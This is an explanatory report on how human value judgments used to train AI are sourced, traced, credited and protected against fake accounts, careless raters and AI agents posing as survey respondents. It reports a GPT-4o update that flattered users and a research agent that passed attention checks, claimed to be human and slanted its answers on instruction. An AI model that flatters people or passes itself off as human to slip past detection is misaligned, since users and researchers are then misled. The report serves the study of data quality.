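# Crediting and verifying the people whose value judgments train AI

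## Who supplies value judgments to AI, and what are credit, provenance and sybil resistance?

Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT train their models partly on human opinion. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones they picked. This method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is most useful where there is no answer key, unlike arithmetic, where a program can check the result. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives poems, explanations and tones of voice as cases where a person has to say which answer is better.

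A value judgment is a person's view of which AI answer, or which rule of conduct for an AI, is better. Preference data is a stored set of these judgments. A contributor is anyone who supplies a judgment, and the collector is the company, researcher or public body that gathers it.

### Where the judgments come from

Raters working under contract are the best documented source of value judgments for AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring 40 contractors, selected by a screening test, for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones. The workforce has since grown. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and criticise possible replies. They are judging on behalf of ChatGPT's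 more than 900 million users. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), such workers include corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Their work is expensive. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one.

Users supply judgments too, often without thinking of it as work. ChatGPT sometimes has users choose the better of two replies, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In April 2025 OpenAI used these clicks, along with other signals, to train an update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, without anyone needing to manipulate the feedback. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with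 sycophancy* (2025) attributed the problem to several changes acting together, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

On open comparison sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), volunteers choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Some collectors use surveys or organised deliberation to ask members of the public what rules an AI should follow.

Developers mostly keep secret how much each source contributes to a given model. They also use preferences generated by other AI models, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He also says it is an open question whether paid workers' judgments carry over to ordinary users or match those of volunteers.

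### From a choice to a changed model

The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, divides the standard RLHF recipe into three stages. A raw language model only continues text, so the developer first trains it on good examples until it answers requests. People then compare answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. In the last stage, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts in the first stage, 33,000 in the second and 31,000 in the third. The third stage needed no human labels because the reward model scored the new answers, which the contributors never saw.

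To turn choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, works through in detail. Suppose the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. With a gap of zero the formula gives 50%. With A ahead by 0.2 it gives 1 / (1 + 0.819), or 55%, and with A ahead by 2 it gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible: every recorded vote for A widens the gap in A's favour and every vote for B narrows it. If 55 of 100 people choose A, the two pulls balance at a gap of about 0.2.

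The formula has no term for the person who chose. In its basic form, it gives every recorded choice the same weight, whether the choice came from a careful reader, a bored one or a program. Much of what the contributor meant is also lost. Collectors often ask contributors to rate how much better the preferred answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that even early work with an eight-point scale reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training.

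Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, chiefly the hired labellers and the researchers themselves. They did not claim to have captured human values in general. They found that other labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate. This is somewhat reassuring, but they called the experiment preliminary and said that broader groups of users needed study.

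### Credit, provenance and the sybil attack

Provenance is the record of who gave a judgment, when, under what conditions, and what the collector did to it afterwards. Published datasets often keep very little of it. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, at first included only the average of five people's scores, but a later version included each person's score. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges other collectors to publish individual scores too, because an average of 3 can come from five people who all gave a 3 or from a group split between 1 and 5.

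Credit is the recognition or payment a contributor receives for a judgment or for its effect on a model. A contractor gets a fee, but someone who clicks a thumbs-down normally gets nothing and may not know that the click could be used as training data.

When a judgment earns money or influence, people have a reason to submit it many times. In a sybil attack, one actor uses many accounts to pass for separate people. The term comes from computer security. John Douceur of Microsoft Research applied it to peer-to-peer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and credited Brian Zill with suggesting the name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* gives "pseudospoofing" as an earlier term. Peer-to-peer networks protect themselves through redundancy, for example by storing a file on several machines so that one bad machine can do little harm. This protection fails if one machine can pose as several.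 A collector who asks five raters the same question to cancel out individual error also relies on redundancy, and can lose its protection if one person poses as several raters.

Douceur proved that, without a central authority to verify identities, sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A stranger can only show that two accounts belong to two parties by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass ten such tests at once. If the tests come one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine and pass any number. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help either, since enough false members can vouch for any number of others.

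The proof does not apply to a system that has the authority. A company that signs contracts with its raters and checks their documents is such an authority, but an open voting site that requires neither is not. Sybil resistance is the degree to which a system prevents one person from holding multiple accounts or makes doing so unprofitable. It depends on how hard an account is to open and how much it is worth. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID so that no single customer could dominate the requests InstructGPT learned from. This limit works only if each customer has one ID, since a customer with ten could submit 2,000 prompts.

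### Is it a human, only once, in their own words, and honest?

Discussions of fake feedback tend to conflate four questions: whether the contributor is human, whether each person has only one account, whether the answer is the person's own, and whether it is honest. A check can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

A rater with five accounts could read every comparison carefully and give the same sincere opinion from each account. That person's view would count five times, even though every answer is human, honest and the rater's own. Checks for automated answers would not catch this rater, and neither would a test of care or skill.

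Real people can also submit AI-generated answers. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their work for doing this. They were real people, so they would have passed an identity check. Their answers can also look better than honest ones. In a sample of 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found that human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, while AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time and matched the human raters in up to 90% of cases. A collector who uses agreement as a sign of quality may therefore rank someone who pastes the question into a chatbot above someone who thinks about it.

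Honesty is the hardest of the four to check, because a verified person with one account can still vote for an employer's product or give the answer that seems likely to please. It is also unclear what honesty requires of a contractor who works from an instruction guide. Lambert asks whether raters follow their instructions or their own values, and a conscientious rater might follow the instructions while privately disagreeing with them.

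Four good answers do not guarantee a preference worth recording. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from sixty years of survey research that people often answer without holding any opinion, out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form a view on the spot from whatever the wording emphasizes. Two raters may also read a word like "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but a collector could easily mistake such inconsistency for carelessness or fraud.

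### Why a dissenter can look like a cheat

Collectors of factual labels can catch careless or dishonest work by mixing in gold questions, which are test items whose answers they already know. Value judgments have no such answer key. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent, which complicated quality control. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dropping the workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model.

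*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes separating noise, which is disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which is disagreement inherent in the question. The distinction is sound, but the data don't come labeled as noise or signal. *NUTMEG* (2025) used simulated raters to show that standard statistical models can make good raters look poor when they belong to groups that systematically disagree.

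Evidence from real raters is scarcer, because collectors usually throw away the answers they reject. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that kept known spammers alongside genuine raters. In those two, most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. The minority who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters look for random answers. The filters often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers.

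There is some case for filtering, though. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that in many comparisons one option is clearly better and disagreement is mostly error. On contested questions, they want collectors to test whether a rater's answers are stable before counting them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. That figure may reflect how much noise the data contained, but it also means that whoever sets the filter decides many close votes.

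Fake accounts can reverse a close vote more easily than a lopsided one. Suppose 100 raters compare a blunt answer, A, with a gentler one, B, and 55 choose A. Someone then opens 11 accounts and votes for B with each, so B wins 56 to 55. Ten accounts would have produced a tie. The fakes make up just under 10% of the 111 accounts. If the collector trains a model only on the majority verdict, the model learns to prefer B instead of A. If the collector trains it on every vote, the Bradley-Terry gap goes from 0.20 in A's favour to 0.02 in B's, and the predicted preference for A drops from 55% to 49.5%. Overturning a vote of 90 to 10 would have taken 81 accounts.

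The 11 fake votes don't look odd on this question, since each agrees with 45 genuine ones. A collector who discounts people for siding with the minority will now discount the 55 who chose A. If 11 more real people had sincerely preferred B, the count would be the same and the reversal would be legitimate, so the collector can distinguish the two cases only by checking the votes' provenance.

### Credit needs a name, candour may need none

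These aims conflict. A collector must be able to find contributors to pay them, and must know which groups they belong to in order to correct for over-representation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* therefore asks for details about the raters as well as their individual answers. But contributors whose answers can be traced to their names have reasons to be careful. If the collector scores them on agreement, it is safest to guess what others will say. If the question concerns religion or politics, a leak could do them harm that far outweighs the fee.

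Deleting names protects privacy less than it seems to. In Cox's account of Project Lily, contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI filters conversations to remove personal information. But some prompts come with a summary of the user's earlier requests, which sometimes includes where the user may live, and OpenAI concedes that sensitive details can get through. These details come from users' conversations, but a long series of one rater's answers to contested questions would probably be revealing too.

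How much a collector must know about a contributor depends on the purpose. To prevent double voting, it only needs to know that the person hasn't already voted. To pay a one-off fee, it needs somewhere to send the money. Crediting someone for a judgment's lasting effect on a model is the most demanding, because the collector must keep the link between the person and the answer for as long as credit is due, and that link could leak.

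## Can a judgment be traced to its contributor and credited for its effect?

A collector can link an answer to a person years later only if someone recorded the link at the time. Public preference datasets vary widely in how much of this record they keep.

### What a detailed record contains

The PRISM dataset records how 1,500 people born in 75 countries reacted to AI answers (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants first filled in a survey about their age, work, education and religion, and wrote a few sentences about their values and how an AI should behave. They then talked to AI models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A pseudonymous ID links each of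 the 68,371 scores to the survey of the person who gave it. The documentation also describes working conditions and reports two cyberattacks that interrupted some people's sessions.

The researchers told participants in the consent form that they would publish the pseudonymised data, and gave them 14 days to withdraw their own. The researchers also promise to remove a person's entries on request, within 30 days of verifying the requester's identity, but they can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

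Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the records to bring back 530 of the participants, who agreed to have their new answers linked to their old ones. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also learned a separate code for each participant. People preferred both to an off-the-shelf model, but the individual version was only slightly ahead of the pooled one. With a median of 19 comparisons per person, knowing who made each comparison did little to improve the model. The better reasons for keeping IDs are auditing, correction and payment, and other researchers have since used PRISM's IDs to look for inconsistent raters.

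Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, with 3,603 contributors in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Contributors gave a reason for their choice in 44% of comparisons. Meta collected their age, gender, ethnicity, education and political leaning, and removed more than 350 people who failed repeated quality or performance checks. The table compares both datasets with HH-RLHF, an older and widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, using figures from the same paper.

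| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Contributors | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Answers separated by contributor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per contributor | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Contributors per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The missing IDs matter most in HH-RLHF because so few people produced it. Its 115 contributors made an average of about 1,470 choices each. If one of them was careless or dishonest, users of the public file can't identify and remove that person's choices. They also can't use the file to work out what a particular contributor is owed.

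Hiring contributors through another company also makes their judgments harder to trace. Meta used a data-labelling company, which it doesn't name. Meta's instructions asked contributors to leave out personal details, because it wanted data that "cannot be traced back to any individual". The labelling company presumably knows who they are, since it has to pay them. This helps protect their privacy, because a leak from Meta alone would not expose names. But crediting them later would require going through the labelling company, which would need to have kept its records. If such a company gave workers a new ID for each client, one person's work for two clients would look like the work of two people.

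### What a digital signature proves

A collector can make records harder to tamper with by having contributors sign them. The contributor's device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed even one character since. Yupp, a site that paid people to compare AI answers, used signed preference records.

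Writing the record to a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers, adds evidence of when the record existed and makes it hard for the collector to delete it unnoticed.

None of this shows that a person thought about the answer. A program can hold a key, and one person can hold fifty keys. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's choice still gets a valid signature. A signature therefore doesn't answer any of the four questions from the previous section. It also covers only the record as signed, so it remains valid even if the collector later reduces an eight-point rating to a win or a loss, or leaves the record out of training.

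Signatures work well for settling disputes about what a contributor submitted. If a company accuses a contractor of bad work, the contractor could use signed records to show what they sent.

Permanent ledgers make it hard to keep promises like PRISM's to remove data on request. A common compromise is to keep the record in an ordinary database and put only its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, on the ledger. With preference data, the hash can still reveal what the contributor chose. A comparison has only two likely results, so an outsider who knows the question and the contributor's ID could compute the hash for each and see which one matches the ledger. Adding a long random number to the record before computing the hash prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

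### Credit by name

Volunteer projects often reward contributors with recognition. Cohere's Aya project, which collected prompts and answers in 65 languages, scored its contributors and offered some of them co-authorship. OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot, ranked its volunteers on a public leaderboard. Few contributors become co-authors. The 2024 paper on the Aya dataset has 33 authors, while the project had about 3,000 contributors.

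Points for completed work reward volume and don't measure whether a judgment changed a model. But they give contributors little reason to open a second account, since splitting the same work between two accounts lowers the rank of both. That protection disappears if contributors rate one another, because a second account can then rate the first highly.

Recognition is also more likely to attract people who can use a line on a CV or a place on a leaderboard professionally. Zhang and colleagues list OpenAssistant among the datasets whose contributors are unrepresentative.

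Public credit would be a poor fit for PRISM's participants because many of their conversations concern abortion, religion or disputes at work. The PRISM paper thanks the Prolific participants as a group but lists each researcher's role. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin", noting that the people whose feedback makes RLHF work do not usually share in the profits. Sharing those profits would require some measure of what each person's judgments were worth.

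### The Shapley value of a judgment

The best-known measure of a contributor's effect is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is the average improvement in the model when that contributor's judgments are added to the training set, taken over every order in which the contributors could be added. The average is needed because the same judgments may improve the model a lot if they are added first and hardly at all if they are added last.

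Let *n* be the number of contributors and *v(S)* the quality of a model trained on the judgments of a group *S*, according to some fixed test. The Shapley value of contributor *i* is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves *i* out. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is the improvement *i* brings at that point. The values of all contributors add up to the whole improvement over the untrained starting model, so a collector could use them to divide a fixed pot of money.

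The difficulty is that every possible group of contributors needs its own training run, so n contributors require 2ⁿ − 1 runs. The 40 contractors behind InstructGPT would have required about 1.1 trillion runs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes this kind of repeated retraining as infeasible even for moderately sized models.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut for methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers train one model per data source, all from the same starting point, and record how much each source raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer. Adding up these changes predicts how a model trained on any combination of sources would rank the answers. The prediction is exact if training is perfect. In tests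 on four small language models, its error was never more than twice the variation between repeated runs of the same training. For nine sources, the shortcut cut the number of training runs from 511 to nine.

This is a large saving, but the method has not yet been used to value any person's judgments. The nine sources were parts of UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from AI models. Applying the method to each contributor in Community Alignment would take 3,603 training runs, most of them on a few dozen comparisons. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that each item's marginal contribution shrinks as a dataset grows. An error comparable to the variation between training runs may be tolerable when valuing a ninth of a dataset, but it could easily be larger than one person's whole contribution.

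A source's measured value also depends on the test used. Tamine and colleagues scored the same nine sources with three reward models and got broadly consistent results, though two sources stood apart from the rest under one model. A contributor's pay would therefore depend partly on the collector's choice of reward model.

### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate what would happen if training gave one judgment slightly more weight, and whether the model's error on a chosen test set would rise or fall. The estimate is

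influence(i) = − ∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(i)

Here the gradient ∇ℓ(i) lists how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter its error on judgment *i*, and ∇L(test) does the same for the test set. *H* is a table of second derivatives that measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the parameters. Giving the judgment more weight would increase the model's test error if the result is positive and reduce it if the result is negative.

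In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this to a reward model with 8 billion parameters, training only 42 million of them. Even then, *H* would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so they used an approximation that needs only the gradients. Each gradient was 160 megabytes, or 16 terabytes for 100,000 judgments. Compressing each one to 256 kilobytes reduced the total to about 26 gigabytes. The compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. The earlier method they compared it with took 28.8 hours.

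To test whether the scores could identify bad judgments, they reversed 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons so that the longer answer won. When given a random reversed label and a random untouched one, the method ranked the reversed label as more harmful about 80% of the time. For labels altered to favour flattery, it ranked the altered label as more harmful 71% of the time. They then scored the original HH-RLHF labels and had people review the 100 that looked most harmful. The reviewers judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

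That is useful for deciding which labels to check again, but it would be a harsh way to set pay, since the reviewers agreed with 38 of the 100 flagged labels and called another 15 a tie.

A deeper problem with using these scores for value judgments is that whoever picks the test set in effect decides which answers are right, when value judgments were supposed to be the cases with no agreed right answer. Min and colleagues looked for a bias towards length by building a test set in which the preferred answers were short. A contributor who sincerely likes detailed answers would look harmful on that test. When Min and colleagues took the test set from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

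It is also uncertain whether influence functions scale to large models. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* notes that a gradient is as large as the model, so storing one for every example is impractical at billions of parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

Some judgments seem to have little effect on the model they are used to train. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined an open reward model after its makers had trained it on HH-RLHF. In 26% of pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. In 8% of pairs, it had scored the human's preferred answer higher before this training but no longer did afterwards. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to noise in the dataset. A contributor whose preferred answer received the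 lower score may have done careful work, but payment by effect would give them little or nothing for it.

### The second account

Shapley payments become easy to exploit if one person can run several accounts. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a simple example. Two sellers, A and B, offer identical data. Either copy alone produces the full benefit, so whichever seller comes first in a random order gets all the credit, and each has a Shapley value of one half. If A opens a second account and sells the same data again, each of the three accounts comes first a third of the time and gets a third of the credit. A's total share rises to two thirds and B's falls to one third, although the data is no better than before.

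A contributor can profit from false accounts without copying data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers two contributors, A and B, whose data is worthless separately and valuable together. Each gets half. If A divides the same data between two accounts, so that all three accounts are essential, each account gets a third and A again ends up with two thirds. The paper uses this example to prove that no rule can pay every account exactly its Shapley value and also make false accounts unprofitable in all cases.

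The proof does not rule out rules that make false accounts expensive. In both examples, A's share goes from 1/2 with one account to 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. If the pot is $100, the second account brings in $16.67 and the third $8.33. A would therefore stop at two accounts if each false account cost $10, and would open none if each cost $20. The incentive to cheat can be stronger with more contributors. If 100 people's data were all essential, someone who opened a second account would multiply their pay by 1.98 under Burnat and Davidson's formula.

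Influence scores, by contrast, add up across judgments, so a person who spreads the same judgments over several accounts gets the same total credit. But someone who submits each judgment twice would get roughly twice the credit, at least in a large dataset where one more copy hardly changes the model.

### What the replication-proof rules give up

Researchers have proposed several payment rules under which copying data does not increase a contributor's pay. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves this for two existing measures when copies add nothing to the value of the data. The Banzhaf value is the average improvement from adding a contributor to each possible group of other contributors, with every group counted equally. Leave-one-out measures how much worse the full model would be without that contributor.

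The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out both have drawbacks when A and B contribute identical data. With one account each, A adds 1 to the empty group and 0 to the group containing B, so A's Banzhaf value is a half, and so is B's. If A opens a second account with the same data, there are four possible groups of other accounts for each account to join, and it adds value only to the empty one. Each account therefore gets a quarter, which leaves A's total unchanged but halves B's pay. Under leave-one-out, nobody is paid in either case, because removing one account leaves identical data in the model's training set.

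| Rule | Pay to A and B, one account each | Pay to A and B after A adds an account | Total paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Group identical data, share equally by account | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value for each known person | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

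Scaling the Banzhaf payments up to use the whole pot would bring the problem back, since three equal accounts would again receive a third each. Any rule that treats identical accounts alike and pays out the full amount must give A two thirds.

Another approach is to pay for varied data. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a rule that values a dataset by its volume, a mathematical measure of how spread out the data points are. An exact copy adds no volume, so it earns nothing. But the measure rewards variety even when it doesn't improve the model, and Burnat and Davidson observe that it doesn't handle paraphrased copies or data split between accounts.

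*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) defends against what it calls the shell company attack, in which one group splits its data among several smaller ones to raise its total valuation. Burnat and Davidson note that the defence covers only a fixed dataset, so it doesn't address contributors who add copies or altered versions of data.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping similar items, keeping one representative of each group and calculating Shapley values for the groups. The accounts in a group then share its payment. In a simulation with eight data providers, an attacker who used several accounts and copied data earned 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley payments. Grouping reduced this to 0.96 times. When the attacker divided data between three accounts without copying any, grouping made almost no difference (1.60 times before and 1.61 after), because no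 two items were similar enough to reveal that the accounts were linked. The figure fell to 1.00 only when the system was told who owned each account.

With a looser definition of similarity, the system also grouped honest, independent contributors together, and the attacker who divided data without copying it earned 1.84 times the honest amount, more than with no defence. The right setting depended on the material, as stricter settings worked on photographs but failed on news articles.

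These rules fit preference data less well than they fit photographs. In the earlier example of 100 raters, 55 people chose the same answer to the same question, so their records would be identical apart from the ID. A system that takes identical records for copies would pay those 55 people as if they were one, even though the collector wanted to find out how many people agreed. The proofs assume that a copy adds nothing, but a second person's independent agreement adds information. As Burnat and Davidson note, the collector can't tell from identical records whether two accounts have the same owner. The last row of the table works only because it assumes the collector already knows which accounts share an owner.

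### What tracing costs in privacy

Paying people for the effect of their judgments requires a link between each person and their answers. That link has no natural end date, because a judgment's effect changes with each new model. After two years, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned, which shows that a collector can maintain such links but should not expect to find everyone.

Kirk and colleagues removed names, checked the text for personal information and prohibited attempts to identify participants, but say that a risk of identification remains. Each later study that links new answers to the old ones makes a participant's profile more distinctive. Publishing payments can also reveal contributors' preferences. For example, if a test favours religious answers, readers can guess from each account's earnings who prefers them.

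A collector can reduce the risk by keeping names and judgments in separate places, as a labelling company and its client may already do, or by paying contributors once and then destroying the link between their names and judgments. Without that link, contributors can't claim credit later, and the collector can't honour a late request for deletion because nobody can tell which judgments belong to the person asking.

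Disclosure laws have begun to cover this kind of data, but they require only summaries. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, and it counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the types of labels, whether the developer bought or licensed the data and whether it includes personal information. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for that summary includes data used for alignment. Neither law requires developers to name contributors, report their pay or tell them which models were trained on their judgments.

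## How much participation is fake, careless or strategic, and does payment attract it?

AI developers rarely publish how many judgments they throw out or why, so most of the evidence on fake participation comes from paid online surveys. Rating AI answers is similar work. PRISM recruited its contributors on Prolific, which also recruits for thousands of ordinary surveys, and choosing between two AI answers is much like choosing between two opinions on a questionnaire. But many contract raters do the work as a regular job under closer supervision, so survey figures are only a rough guide to their behavior.

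Five kinds of behaviour spoil this data. Scripted bots are simple programs that fill in forms without interpreting the questions. AI agents use a language model to read each question and answer it as a person would. Some real people paste the questions into a chatbot and submit what it writes, and others click through without reading. Still others form a view and deliberately report a different one. Estimates of "fraud" often combine these behaviours.

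### Bots that were really people

The psychologists Webb and Tangney reported in 2022 that fewer than 3% of the responses they collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* explains why other researchers rejected this figure. Webb and Tangney had used the site's unfiltered data, included people who never finished, and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. An attention check is a question that any careful reader should get right, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. Real people fail these checks fairly often. Justin Sulik of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, one of the critics, expects 5% to 10% of online responses to be junk, depending on the platform.

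Leib Litman and his colleagues investigated the suspicious accounts. When shown pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, 96% of the account holders gave the Indian name. The account holders also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a common human bias. The researchers then held video interviews with people whose answers had looked like a bot's. They also found online networks where people swapped advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale.

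Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells screening against such accounts, though it could presumably sell screening against bots just as well. The trade in IDs is a problem for any collector who checks identity only at sign-up, because someone who buys an account doesn't have to pass the checks the seller passed.

### Can AI agents get into survey panels?

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described an AI agent built to take surveys. Each run used a new persona with an age, education, income, home state and political party. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. OpenAI's o4-mini model generated the answers, and another part of the program could enter them with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing errors.

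He tested the agent 300 times on each of 20 attention checks from published research, and it passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that researchers sometimes use to expose AI because they are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. When asked to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was an AI, it typed 17 every time.

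The agent could also be instructed to slant its answers. With its ordinary instructions, it named China as America's main military rival in 86% of runs. After Westwood added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China, it did so in 12%. Seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign averaged about 1,600 respondents, and he calculated that 10 to 52 slanted respondents would have changed the leader in each.

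Some press coverage claimed more than the experiment showed. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent had evaded detection 99.8% of the time, but that figure covers only the attention checks. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for his experiments without the part of the program that imitates a person at a keyboard. He demonstrated the complete system on Qualtrics, a widely used survey program, but did not test whether it could join a commercial panel and stay there.

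*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that runs its own panel account without human involvement. Its main objection is that Westwood showed that agents can complete surveys from a link but wrote as if he had also shown that they could maintain panel accounts. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each account over time, examine the devices people use and look for unusual patterns across many surveys, so an agent would have to get past these checks repeatedly.

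The objection is fair, but it has less force when a real person opens an account, passes the checks and then lets an agent do the surveys. That account could have a long, honest history, so only the device checks or a change in the account's activity would reveal the agent.

Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them to Qualtrics, which he considered too easy to misuse. Other researchers can therefore repeat his tests of the answers but not his demonstration on a live survey page. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withheld his code, which overstates what he kept back. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply on May 22, 2026.

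Several researchers then looked for AI agents on real survey panels. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms, using a tool that checks the respondent's survey environment for signs of automation. The tool flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that about 16% of 400 MTurk responses were flagged, or roughly 64, compared with under 1% of about 4,800 from the other 12 suppliers.

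The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers had three AI chatbots take the same survey, the chatbots did better than humans on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues concluded that most of the flagged accounts were old-fashioned scripted bots. They found that differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents mattered several times more than agents did.

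Prolific built the detection tool and paid for the study. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, and one other author work for the company, and a third, David Rothschild, used to advise it. Gordon and Rothschild also signed the reply to Westwood. The remaining authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. The company has a clear interest in the result. In an open letter in May 2026, its chief executive cited the study while questioning whether agents were as common as people feared (Bradley, 2026).

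Westwood had turned down an invitation to work on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody could verify the claims, because the company had not given outside researchers its detection tool. Prolific sells the tool's checks to customers who run studies in Qualtrics, but that doesn't let critics examine how the checks work. Natalia Pinzón, who studies fraud in online surveys and was not involved in the study, called it rigorous.

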